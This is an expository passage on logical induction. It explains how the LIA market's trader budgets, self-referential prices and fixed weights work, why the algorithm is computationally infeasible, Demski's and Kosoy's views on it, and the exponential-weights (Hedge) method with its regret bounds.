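LIA never changes a trader's weight in the sum, however well or badly its heuristic has done. The methods described later, which need less computation, raise or lower the weights according to past success. LIA instead records past success in the amount of money each trader has left to bet.

Suppose two traders in the shortcut example bet on even-numbered questions while the market price is 80 cents. One buys a share each time and the other sells one, and both wait for each bet to settle before making the next. The shortcut is always right on these questions, so each settled bet earns the buyer 20 cents and costs the seller 20 cents. After five bets, the buyer's copy with a $1 budget has $2 to bet with, while the seller's copy with a $1 budget has nothing left and stops. The seller's copy with a $10 budget lasts for 50 bets.

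The buyer's orders don't automatically grow as it wins. Budgeter can only reduce an order, so the buyer's own program must order more shares. It can do this by writing a formula for its past gains into its strategy, since its earlier trades depend only on earlier prices. If it keeps ordering one share at a time, its extra money makes no difference until it has a run of losses.

A losing trader's influence shrinks in steps as its copies run out of money. The copy with a $1 budget, which has half of the trader's total weight, stops when the trader's running total first reaches −$1 in some plausible world. The $2 copy, with a quarter of the weight, stops at −$2, and the $3 copy, with an eighth, stops at −$3. Each extra dollar of possible losses therefore halves the weight of the copies still trading. Later gains do not restart the stopped copies, but they give the remaining ones more money to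 bet with.

Proofs affect prices through these accounts too. Only Budgeter uses what the deductive process has proven. MarketMaker checks every way of making the sentences true or false, including some that make φ and "not φ" both true. Once the deductive process has proven φ, a trader that buys φ at 90 cents makes 10 cents per share in every plausible world, so its budget doesn't limit how much it can buy. A trader that sells φ at 90 cents loses 10 cents per share, so its copy with a $1 budget can sell only ten shares. As the sellers run out of money, the price has to move towards $1 to keep the combined trader from profiting.

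A heuristic that has never been wrong can still lose nearly all its influence when proofs are slow, because Budgeter counts a possible loss until a proof rules it out. Suppose its trader sets no limit on unsettled bets and buys one share a day at 80 cents, and every share takes 1,000 days to settle. By the time the first proof arrives, every copy of the trader with a budget of $800 or less has stopped, and the remaining copies together have only 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the trader's original weight.

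## How rules about rules are judged without a further level

A trader that bets on when another heuristic works makes money the same way as every other trader. It profits if its advice about that heuristic is good, so logical induction doesn't need a separate set of rules to assess the advice, then another set to assess those rules, and so on without end.

### One market for every level

In the shortcut example, the guesses are always right on even-numbered questions and right 60% of the time on odd-numbered ones. Suppose φₙ, the sentence that the guess on question n is right, costs 80 cents on every question, and a trader buys one share on each even number and sells one on each odd number. Over 1,000 questions its accounts look like this:

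- On the 500 even numbers it pays $400 and receives $500.
- On the 500 odd numbers it receives $400 and pays out $300, because 300 of the guesses are right.

The trader makes $200, an average of 20 cents a share. A limit on unsettled bets would make it skip some questions but would not change the average.

The profit shrinks as the prices come to reflect the split:

| Price on even numbers | Price on odd numbers | Average profit per share |
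|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| $0.90 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| $0.98 | $0.62 | $0.02 |
| $1.00 | $0.60 | nothing |

Prices on odd numbers settle at 60 cents only if no other efficiently computable rule can tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. If such a rule exists, a trader that uses it can still profit at 60 cents, so the prices have to move again.

The market can also judge the rule for how long a pattern must hold before the agent trusts it. Suppose two traders look for patterns among the even numbers and among the multiples of each odd number from 3 to 101. One trusts a pattern after ten right guesses in a row, and the other waits for thirty. Only the even numbers are a real pattern. The other fifty groups alternate between odd and even numbers, so the shortcut is right on 80% of each.

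Ten consecutive multiples of 3 include five odd numbers, so the chance that all ten guesses are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The less patient trader therefore accepts an average of about four false patterns among the fifty. If shares cost 90 cents and it buys one for each pattern it accepts, it gains 10 cents on the even numbers and loses an average of about 39 cents on the false patterns. The trader that waits for thirty right guesses almost never accepts a false pattern, and gains nearly 10 cents. The trader with the better standard of evidence makes money and the other loses it, even though the market has no special procedure for comparing standards.

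This works for any number of levels. Let S be a trader's order, such as "buy one share of φₙ". A rule about when to trust that trader multiplies S by a weight w₁ between 0 and 1. A rule about when to trust the first rule multiplies the result by another weight, w₂. After k levels, the order is

w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ × S.

The product of the weights is also a number between 0 and 1, so the stack of rules places the same kind of order as a trader with a single weight. If a program can compute the stack's order quickly enough, the stack is already on LIA's list of traders.

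A single trader in the market can carry out even the kind of procedure that required Lipman to go beyond all the finite levels. Its program can consult one level on day 1, two on day 2, and so on. It counts as an ordinary trader as long as it writes out each day's order in polynomial time.

A trader can act on a rule about another trader only by betting. If its rule is that trader 12 is unreliable, it can take the other side of trader 12's bets. It can also buy shares in the sentence "trader 12 will have lost money by day 5,000", which is a claim about a computation. But the price of that sentence doesn't affect trader 12's budget.

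Rules about rules also help with heuristics that arrive late. A trader that discovers the even-number pattern on day 1,000 earns nothing for the earlier results that fit it. To give such a pattern credit anyway, Sam Eisenstat suggested that another trader could bet in advance that a particular method of finding patterns will produce reliable ones. If that trader has made money this way, it can bet on the even-number pattern as soon as the method finds it. It has to specify the method in advance, so it can't get credit for a pattern that only looks obvious afterwards.

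### Prices for sentences about prices

An agent checking its own reasoning also needs to know what it currently believes. Let ψₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of φₙ is between 75 and 85 cents". ψₙ has a price like any other sentence, and that price is a belief about a belief.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences become accurate, a result they call introspection. Choose any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δ₁, δ₂, … that shrinks to zero. There is then a sequence of errors ε₁, ε₂, …, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

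- If the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

The theorem does not cover prices within δₙ of the ends of the interval, because traders must respond continuously to prices. It also gives no useful guarantee for a single early day. On day 12, the price of ψ₁₂ may be badly wrong because the market has not yet learned how ψ₁₂ relates to φ₁₂.

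The result holds because a trader's order for ψₙ can depend on that day's price of φₙ. If φₙ costs 80 cents and ψₙ costs 60 cents, the trader can buy ψₙ and make 40 cents once the deductive process has computed that day's prices. If such chances kept coming up, a trader that limited its unsettled bets could exploit the market.

One could ask about the price of ψₙ, then about the price of a sentence about that price, and so on without end. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the same worry about the principle that someone who knows something should also know that they know it. They say it isn't clear where the recursion should stop.

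Each new question adds a sentence to the market without requiring a new method of evaluation. MarketMaker finds the prices of φₙ and ψₙ in a single search, so neither has to be priced first, and the deductive process can settle claims about both. On any given day, LIA gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, so its beliefs about its own beliefs always stop at some level, but the agent can still use the price of φₙ.

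The market's estimate of its own price can be accurate even when the price is wrong. For example, the market could correctly estimate that φₙ is priced at 80 cents on even-numbered questions, when the price should be $1. Correcting the price requires the trader with the rule about even numbers.

The sentence χ is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's prices for a sequence of such sentences approach the threshold the sentences mention, even though sentences like these seem to make accurate beliefs impossible. If the threshold is 80 cents, the prices end up so close to it that no efficiently computable trader can reliably tell which side they will fall on, and to such a trader the sentences look true about 80% of the time.

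### Trusting later prices

An agent deciding whether to think for longer needs a reason to expect better estimates later. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the market's prices come to reflect this trust in later estimates. Today's price of a sentence approaches the market's current expectation of its price on a chosen later day. If the market expected the price of φₙ to rise from 60 to 70 cents, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

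A related theorem covers what the agent should think if it learns what its later price for φ will be. Even if the agent now considers φ unlikely, the probability it gives φ on the condition that the later price is above 95 cents approaches roughly 95% or more.

The theorem allows exceptions. One involves the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". The sentence is false if its later price is exactly 50 cents, so the market can give it a probability near zero conditional on that price. If the agent learns only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

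These results give the agent a general reason to trust further thinking, so it doesn't have to justify each extra hour of thinking separately. But they describe what happens as n grows. Early on, the traders that set poor prices for φ also set the prices for sentences about later prices, so the agent's trust in its future estimates may be just as unjustified.

### Demski on learning at every level

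In *Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) applies this way of thinking to the question of what someone should do. The answer depends on the person's goals and beliefs. They may be unsure of their goals, and of which decision theory to use to turn uncertain goals and beliefs into a choice. Someone can reasonably doubt how to use any list of inputs that seems complete, which adds another input. Demski proposes learning at all of these levels instead of choosing one as the foundation.

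Bayesian reasoning is an example of a foundation, because it fixes the laws of probability, a prior and a rule for updating, and everything else follows from them. Demski argues that the laws give too little guidance to a reasoner with limited time, that updating is more complicated than Bayes' rule, and that a hypothesis can't be judged by its description length alone. He says logical induction makes progress on all three problems. Even so, he would prefer a theory that doesn't depend on having found the right level, whether that is probability theory or logical induction one level above it.

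Demski uses two kinds of infinity to explain how a level could oversee itself. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every finite number, but ω + 1 comes after ω. A judge placed above every finite level would be like ω, since one could still add a judge above it. The first infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, measures the size of a collection, and adding one to it leaves it unchanged (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀). Demski wants a level like ℵ₀, where adding another level changes nothing because the level already oversees itself. The market has this property for rules that one program can run in time, because a trader that judges other traders is itself a trader.

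Demski's practical interest is in AI systems that learn human values from feedback. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later post in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, considers a system with two levels. Hypotheses at the lower level predict data, and hypotheses at the upper level predict which of the lower ones are harmful. People can correct the lower level, but nothing checks the upper level, whose hypotheses are just as likely to be harmful. Demski therefore wants hypotheses to judge each other and themselves, and wants lessons learned at one level to carry over to the others.

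He says in the comments that he does not know how to build this. How strongly the system endorses a hypothesis could depend on that same endorsement. A new observation would also shift some hypotheses directly and others indirectly, by shifting the hypotheses that approve or disapprove of them. It is unclear how to update all of these at once.

Logical induction only partly meets Demski's aims. It puts all levels in one market, but it judges a trader only by its profits, not by its reasoning. A trader that profits through bad reasoning keeps its influence until it starts losing money. The market also relies on proofs to settle its bets permanently, whereas Demski assumes that no feedback about values is beyond question. The theory therefore works much better for judging estimates of mathematical facts than for judging values.

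### Markets with fewer built-in rules

In *Market Logic I* (November 2025), Demski considers whether such a market needs an outside judge. The post describes a market whose goods don't have to be sentences. It values a trader's holdings at current prices instead of in every plausible world, so a trader gains by predicting how prices will change. An outside source can fix the price of a good, as a proof does in logical induction. But Demski points out that a rich enough trader could have the same effect by betting against any movement away from a chosen price. The deductive process would then be a very rich trader within the market.

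This removes the last outside check. A proof settles a dispute about φₙ no matter how much money the traders on the wrong side have. Without that check, if the richest trader does not follow the proofs, its money could hold prices at the wrong level for a long time. Demski calls his account a sketch and does not prove a counterpart to the theorem that no efficiently computable trader can exploit LIA.

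*Market Logic II*, which followed a day later, adds contracts on the prices themselves. For example, a contract might pay out if some good costs at least 7 cents on day 4. Traders can settle the contract by looking up the price, without waiting for a proof about the pricing program.

Demski then asks what logic these contracts follow. If a good G costs 70 cents, a bet against it is worth 30 cents. A contract for "G or not G" that pays whichever is worth more is worth 70 cents, although classical logic would make it worth $1. Another version of "or" adds the two values, up to a maximum of $1, and so gives $1. The result resembles Łukasiewicz logic, in which sentences can be partly true.

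The posts show how much depends on the rules for settling bets, though they don't show that classical logic is wrong. *Market Logic II* argues that betting arguments for the laws of probability are often "rigged" in favour of their conclusions. For example, the argument that the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to $1 assumes that one of the two bets will definitely pay.

An earlier draft of logical induction made this assumption as an explicit trading rule, according to *Market Logic I*. If a sentence cost 50 cents and its negation 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange the pair for 20 cents. No trader could profit from believing that the exchange was a mistake.

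### What the market never judges

The logic is fixed, and so are LIA's list of traders, their weights and the rule for setting prices. No trader's success or failure changes any of them. Logical induction may therefore seem to have moved the regress instead of ending it, since someone could still ask why the agent should trust this list and these weights.

A commenter called Bunthut makes a similar objection to Demski's *Normativity*. Bunthut argues that a system that can revise itself still needs some fixed assumptions, which it cannot revise. Demski accepts that a rigid learning system may remain underneath, and compares it to computer hardware, which doesn't change but places very few limits on what programs can do. He also notes that a system committed to Bayes' rule can learn a wide range of hypotheses but can never learn to stop using the rule.

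Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems support the comparison with hardware, at least in the long run. The order of the list doesn't affect their proof, and a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, one could set every price to zero on day 23, and all the guarantees would still hold.

LIA's fixed weights can also face a kind of competition. A trader can run several quick heuristics and combine their bets using its own weights. If those weights work better than LIA's, the trader can profit from the difference. But its influence still depends on its place on the list.

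These replies do little to help an agent that has to act soon. The proof's limit on a trader's gains doubles with each place down the list. Suppose a trader buys φₙ on even-numbered questions at 80 cents, holding one unsettled share at a time. If it is first on the list, it can make its 20-cent profit fewer than 60 times, but if it is number 100, the limit allows more than 10³¹ times. The heuristic is equally good in both positions, but the guarantee is useful only in the first, and whoever wrote the list chose the trader's position.

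The starting choices may permanently affect the prices of some sentences. If the axioms prove neither φ nor its negation, the criterion requires only that the price of φ converge to a value strictly between $0 and $1. No proof ever bankrupts the traders on either side, so the final price can depend on which traders started with more money.

The objection is therefore right that something remains unjudged, but this alone does not refute the theory. If Icard is right, every agent must at some point act on a rule it has not reasoned about. For questions that proofs eventually settle, LIA's fixed parts affect how soon the agent learns which heuristics to trust, but have much less effect on what it can eventually learn. Meta-induction takes less computation but is more limited, because it can only learn to use heuristics in its fixed pool.

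### The cost of thinking

The regress that worried Savage concerned how much computation it takes to judge rules, as well as whether those judgments can be trusted. Logical induction does not address the amount of computation, because its market does not penalize traders for how much they use.

Suppose two traders always place the same bets, but on day n one needs n² steps to work them out and the other needs n⁵. On day 1,000, the first needs a million steps and the second a million billion. Both earn the same profit, and LIA runs both programs if its list gives each enough time. In the shortcut example, LIA does not compare the half point per question gained from the split with the computation needed to find the split.

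Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited time, and claim that their algorithm has twelve of them. The properties it lacks include running efficiently and directing effort to the claims that matter for a decision. They call the algorithm "purely inductive" because it does not address what to think about or how to think with few resources.

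A logical inductor can still hold beliefs about how long computations take. A trader can bet on "the computation for question n takes more than a million steps", and its profits will show whether it predicts running times well. An agent could use those prices to decide whether to run the computation or rely on the shortcut. But it would first have to compute the prices, which could take far longer than answering the question. Logical induction ignores all of this time, which can be much longer than the ten minutes of planning that Hacking ignored.

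## Why the method is too slow to run

LIA runs in rounds called "days", each of which lasts as long as its computation takes. An agent running LIA would have to wait because each day's prices take a long time to compute, and because a very large number of days may pass before the prices reflect a useful heuristic. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computation time per day and the number of days needed, and they leave its size as an open problem.

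### The cost of one day

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists traders and tries out prices. They say they chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. Any claim that LIA takes exponential or double-exponential time therefore needs further assumptions, but we can see from the construction which steps take a lot of computation.

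Running the traders already takes too long. LIA's list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, so it includes a program that never stops, paired with a limit of n¹⁰ steps. Once this pair joins, LIA runs it for n¹⁰ steps on each day n and gets no trade. On day 1,000 that is 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 30,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. The same program appears again with n¹¹, n¹² and so on, so the number of steps per day eventually exceeds every polynomial, whatever the order of the list. Moving the larger time limits further down the list would delay this growth, but also delay every heuristic that needs the extra time.

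The budgets add to the work because TradingFirm can treat a trader's copies as one only when their budgets exceed the most the trader could have lost. A program needs just 101 digits to write an order for 10¹⁰⁰ shares. If one trader places such an order, TradingFirm has to compute a separately scaled order for each of more than 10¹⁰⁰ budgets, at least if it follows the definition literally.

LIA also has to value trades in many worlds. If the traders bet on m logically independent sentences, there are 2ᵐ ways of making them true or false. This is about 1,000 for 10 sentences, 10¹⁵ for 50, and 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

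MarketMaker could avoid most of this work. It doesn't use the logical relations between sentences, so it can find the combined trader's best case one sentence at a time, counting a sentence as true if the trader is buying it and false if the trader is selling it. For 300 sentences, this takes about 300 steps.

Budgeter cannot use this shortcut because it checks only plausible worlds, where the truth of one sentence can limit which others are true. Suppose a trader sells a share of a long sentence that joins hundreds of simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". To find out whether the trader could lose money, Budgeter has to determine whether the long sentence is true in any plausible world. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

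Budgeter also needs the day's proofs, and finding them can take a lot of computation too. In the standard example, the deductive process on day n finds every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters, so a prover that checked them all would not get far past day 10. The theory works with any deductive process that eventually proves the same theorems, so an agent could use one that produces fewer proofs a day, but its traders would then wait longer for their bets to settle.

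The last slow step is the search for prices. MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one at a time, without using the failed lists to choose the next one. On day 10, it has to keep the combined trader's possible gain below about a tenth of a cent. If the traders bet on 20 sentences and MarketMaker considers prices a tenth of a cent apart, there are about 10⁶⁰ lists to try. Some traders' orders change so sharply with the price that MarketMaker would need to consider prices even closer together.

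For a single sentence, MarketMaker could search much faster by starting at 50 cents, moving the price up if the combined trader is buying and down if it is selling, and halving the size of the move each time. Ten moves would give a price accurate to a tenth of a cent. But this doesn't extend to many sentences, and no known method always finds Brouwer's fixed points quickly in many dimensions.

### How many days the guarantee allows

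Even if an agent could compute each day's prices quickly, it would still need to know how many days to wait. The proof that no trader can exploit LIA limits a trader's gains. If trader k never falls as low as −b dollars, it can keep profiting from the market's mistakes until its gains approach 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

For trader 20 with b = 1, the limit is about $6.3 million. Suppose this trader buys one share a day at 90 cents, and each share turns out by the next day to be worth $1. The trader gains 10 cents a day, so the price could stay at 90 cents for about 63 million days without contradicting the guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give this figure, which is an upper bound that follows from two of their lemmas. The calculation assumes that all the other traders lose everything they can and that MarketMaker gives away the full dollar that its allowances add up to, so prices could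 improve much sooner in practice.

The bound also limits only how many such mistakes the market makes, so they could come at any time. The market might price the trader's questions correctly for a billion days and then start to misprice them.

A better betting strategy lowers the bound considerably. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed the traders in their proofs to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer traders could profit faster. For example, a trader could bet more as it wins. If it always stakes 99% of its money on shares that cost 90 cents and turn out to be worth $1, its money grows by 11% with each bet. The table compares this strategy with buying one share at a time, for traders that start with $1 and whose heuristic is always right.

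| Position on the list | Limit on gains | Bets to reach the limit, buying one share each time | Bets to reach the limit, staking 99% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6,144 | about 61,000 | about 84 |
| 20 | $6.3 million | about 63 million | about 150 |
| 40 | $6.6 trillion | about 66 trillion | about 283 |
| 100 | $7.6 × 10³⁰ | about 7.6 × 10³¹ | about 681 |

Each further place down the list doubles the number of bets needed to force the price up for a trader that buys one share at a time, but adds only about seven for a trader with growing stakes. Both traders bet on the same questions, so the agent has learned the heuristic once the trader with growing stakes forces the price up.

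A heuristic that is sometimes wrong takes longer, because its trader has to keep more money in reserve. If shares cost 70 cents and 80% of them pay out, the best stake is about a third of the trader's money. At that stake, the trader would need about 600 bets to reach the limit from position 20.

Someone building a practical system could also shorten the time by changing the weights. LIA halves the weight with each place down the list, but the proof works for any weights that add up to a finite total. If trader k had a weight of 1 / (k(k + 1)), the limit for trader 20 with b = 1 would fall from $6.3 million to $2,520. At 10 cents a day, that is about 25,000 days instead of 63 million.

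Two other causes of delay are harder to remove. One is that position 20 is unrealistically early. If the list is ordered by program length, about 10³⁰ shorter programs come before those of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters. Since trader k joins on day k, a heuristic that needs a program this long would not place its first bet for about 10³⁰ days. Reordering the list by hand does not solve this, because the agent is supposed to find the useful heuristics for itself.

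The method is also slow because proofs can take a very long time to arrive. The table counts settled bets, and a trader cannot stake its winnings until a proof has confirmed them. Suppose that the answer to question n arrives on day 2ⁿ, and that a trader waits for each bet to settle before making the next. Its bet on question 1 settles on day 2, its bet on question 2 on day 4, and its bet on question 4 on day 16. The next bet, on question 16, settles on day 65,536. The one after that settles on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. By then the trader has made only five bets. It could spread its money over more questions, but the total it can risk does not grow until some of those bets have settled.

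Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly generate sentences that are all provable, the market eventually prices new ones close to $1 long before their proofs arrive, as in the comparison with Hardy and Ramanujan. But their theorem does not specify how many days pass before the market starts doing this.

### Why no formula can say how long to wait

An agent might accept a very long wait if it knew when the wait would end, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in general, it cannot know. For any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, no program can compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ will always be above 1 − ε if φ is provable.

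The proof shows that a program for f would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. Given a sentence φ, one would run two searches at the same time:

- One looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, the first search eventually finds a proof. The second never finds anything, because by that day the price must already be above 1 − 1/b and stay there.

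If φ is not provable, the first search goes on forever. But a logical inductor's price for a sentence can't converge to $1 unless its axioms prove the sentence, so the price of φ settles below $1, and the second search succeeds for a large enough b. One of the two searches therefore always ends, and we can tell whether φ is provable from which one it is.

The argument doesn't depend on how the market computes its prices, so a better algorithm would not avoid it. It also rules out any computable upper bound on f, because such a bound would work equally well in the two searches. So f must sometimes exceed any given computable function of the sentence's length n, including 2ⁿ and a tower of a thousand powers of 2.

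This result is only a limited objection to logical induction, because the difficulty comes from asking about every sentence that the axioms can prove. An agent that priced every sentence at zero until it found a proof, and at $1 afterwards, would face the same problem, because no program can compute an upper limit on the length of a provable sentence's shortest proof.

The proof also doesn't apply to more limited sets of questions. In the shortcut example, every computation finishes, so the agent could in principle work out how long it must wait for a particular answer. But it cannot rely on a general rule such as "a price that hasn't changed for a million days is final". If φ is the claim that some program eventually stops, its price might stay near 60 cents for a million days and then rise to $1 when the program stops.

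### Why a better algorithm would still be slow

LIA is slow partly because of how Garrabrant and colleagues wrote it, but no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. This follows from an argument that combines several parts of their paper.

Suppose that some program could do this. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence like χ, true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could exploit the market as follows:

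1. On day n, it runs the price program and finds the price of χₙ for itself.
2. It buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise, which gains at least 50 cents either way.
3. It waits until the deductive process settles the bet before it makes another.

For the last step, the trader limits its checks to n steps a day, as the trader that bets on a frequency does. The market's prices are computable, so the deductive process eventually settles every sentence of this kind, and the trader makes infinitely many bets. It never has more than one unsettled bet, so its possible losses stay below $1 while its gains grow without limit. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so an efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and the market is not a logical inductor.

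The continuity rule does not prevent this trade. It limits how a trader's order can change with the market price, but on any given day this trader places a fixed order for one share, because it has already computed which side of 50 cents the price will be on.

The same trader fails against LIA because it doesn't have time to calculate LIA's prices for the day. It would have to run every trader that has joined so far, which after day k includes itself, and it cannot simulate its own full computation and all the others within its own time limit. LIA's slowness therefore helps protect it from these bets.

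An agent that uses the market's prices to choose among heuristics must eventually spend longer computing those prices than it would spend running any efficiently computable heuristic. A market that only has to avoid exploitation by a smaller class of traders can require much less computation.

The argument does not rule out a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but even that could be impractical. For example, n raised to the power log₂ n grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but is already about 10³⁰ by day 1,000.

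The search for prices may be hard for another reason. In 2012, Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade studied calibrated forecasting, in which events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. They showed that an algorithm that quickly achieved even a weak form of calibration over many possible outcomes could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player in a game can gain much by changing only their own strategy, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method for finding one exists. The 2012 result does not apply directly to logical inductors, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they are calibrated only in the long run. But it suggests that a fast method with strong early guarantees would be difficult to find, even for an agent that did not reason about logic.

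### Whether an impractical theory is useful

Garrabrant and colleagues never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and that no program can carry out exactly. Solomonoff's predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards those that predict well.

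LIA starts with almost no information about mathematics, not even what numbers are or what a plus sign means. The deductive process gives it only statements such as "sentence 8,517 is false" and "either sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". From these it eventually develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic, and it would do the same for set theory if given proofs from set theory. This generality helps explain why LIA is so slow. A person looking for patterns in the shortcut's results would start with even and odd numbers, but LIA gives that pattern priority only according to its place on a list of all the patterns it can test.

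Solomonoff's predictor would learn from very few observations, since its total extra error compared with a rival predictor is at most proportional to the length of the rival's program. But no program can compute its predictions. LIA's prices are computable, but they may take an enormous number of days to become accurate. This difference in computability is partly a matter of definition, because limiting the running time of Solomonoff's hypotheses would make his method computable too.

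Garrabrant and colleagues argue that Solomonoff's theory was useful even though it was impossible to run. Its basic approach is to consult many experts, reward those that predict accurately and penalise complicated ones, and this approach is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. They also suggest that economists and game theorists could already use logical inductors in models that now assume people know every logical consequence of their beliefs. This second use seems more likely to succeed, since a model of a limited reasoner can be informative without anyone running it.

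Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, disagreed in 2019 about how much such models are worth. Demski wanted to explain things people seem to do without much trouble, such as estimating how likely an unproven statement of arithmetic is to be true. He accepted that trying to model this ability easily leads to infeasible methods, such as logical induction. But he thought the theory at least gives some idea of what it means to do the task well. Since people clearly don't do it by running LIA, he thought there was still something to understand.

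Kosoy preferred to begin with what an agent should achieve, usually stated as a limit on its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best alternative in some class. She did not believe that using logic would lead to any tractable method that a simpler approach without it could not match, even though an agent can run any program for only a limited time and so might need logic to reason about computations it cannot finish. She was also unconvinced that reasoning about logic has a meaningful connection to acting well, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

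Demski answered with an analogy to prediction. An agent that cares only about rewards still benefits from predicting what it will see, because predictions give it plenty of feedback before it has to act. He argued that practice on logical questions could help in a similar way. Someone who knows the rules of chess, for example, can improve by thinking through possible games, limited mainly by how much time they have to think. Demski wanted a theory that explains this kind of improvement, even if the theory does not immediately lead to a better algorithm.

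Kosoy's alternative was an agent that learns from rewards and has access to a computer. The agent decides which programs to run and for how long, and it can use its spare time to learn facts about them. For example, if its best theory of its surroundings depends on a slow program, it might learn that a faster program always gives the same output, and then use the faster one when it needs to act quickly. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details, but it addresses the choice of what to compute, which logical induction leaves out.

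Both said, however, that logical induction had moved them away from the Bayesian picture, in which every hypothesis describes the whole world, and towards hypotheses that cover only part of it. Kosoy differed in thinking that logic was not the important part. Her objection is the stronger one for an agent that has to choose a heuristic soon, because knowing what ideal prices would look like does not help if the agent can never compute them. But partial hypotheses do not depend on LIA's full list of traders. For example, a heuristic that bets only on even-numbered questions is a partial hypothesis, and recording how well it does takes an agent very little computation.

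## A cheaper method: weighting a fixed pool of heuristics

An agent that can list its heuristics and run them all can give each one a weight, use the weighted average of their forecasts, and reduce the weights of those that do badly. It does not need a market that includes every efficiently computable trader. Machine learning researchers call this problem "prediction with expert advice", and their methods put usefully small limits on how much the agent can lose over a given number of questions.

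### The exponential-weights algorithm

The standard method is exponential weights, or Hedge. Suppose an agent has N heuristics, and each gives a probability for every question. Once the answer arrives, each forecast receives a loss between 0 and 1. One suitable loss is the squared distance from the truth, so a forecast of 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The agent then follows these steps, with the update rule that *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) sets out:

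1. Give each heuristic a weight of 1/N.
2. Run every heuristic on the next question.
3. Forecast the weighted average of their probabilities.
4. When the answer arrives, work out each heuristic's loss ℓ.
5. Multiply each heuristic's weight by e^(−ηℓ).
6. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1 again, and return to step 2.

The agent chooses the learning rate, η. If η is 0.074, a heuristic that has a loss of 1 on a question keeps about 93% of its weight in step 5, while one that has no loss keeps all of it. At that rate, a heuristic whose total loss is 100 higher than another's has less than a thousandth of the other's weight.

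The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single heuristic in the pool. A theorem from a 2006 book by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, says that after T questions the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

If η is small, the first term is large because the agent is slow to abandon bad heuristics. If η is large, the second term is large because the agent overreacts to single results. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives

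regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For 1,000 heuristics and 10,000 questions, this is about 186, or 0.019 per question. With a million heuristics, it would rise only to about 263.

In the shortcut example, a constant forecast of 80% loses an average of 0.16 per question. A heuristic that gives 100% on even numbers and 60% on odd numbers loses 0.12. If that heuristic is one of the 1,000 in the pool, the agent loses at most 0.139 per question over 10,000 questions, wherever the heuristic comes on the list.

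### Why the bound needs no assumption about the questions

To derive the bound, we start every weight at 1 and leave out step 6, so the total weight starts at N. After T questions, the best heuristic's weight is e^(−ηL*), where L* is its total loss, so the total weight is at least e^(−ηL*).

But the total also has to shrink when the agent does badly, because the agent's loss is high only if heuristics with a lot of weight have high losses. If the agent loses ℓ on a question, the total falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. Writing L for the agent's total loss, this gives

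e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which is the theorem.

The proof uses only the facts that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that an average forecast never loses more than the average of the separate losses. Both facts hold for any sequence of answers, including one that an opponent chooses after seeing the agent's forecasts. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) likewise analyses ways of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s without assuming anything about what generates it.

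Some answers, such as which of two proofs to check first, cannot be averaged. For these, the agent can pick a heuristic at random, using the weights as probabilities. The same bound applies to its expected loss, as long as each heuristic's loss does not depend on the random pick.

The best η depends on T, which the agent may not know. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that if the agent instead uses η = √(4 ln N / t) on question t, its regret after any number of questions T is at most √(T ln N). For 10,000 questions, this raises the bound from 186 to 263. Another general method probably can't do much better, because the best analysis of Hedge matches a lower bound (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025).

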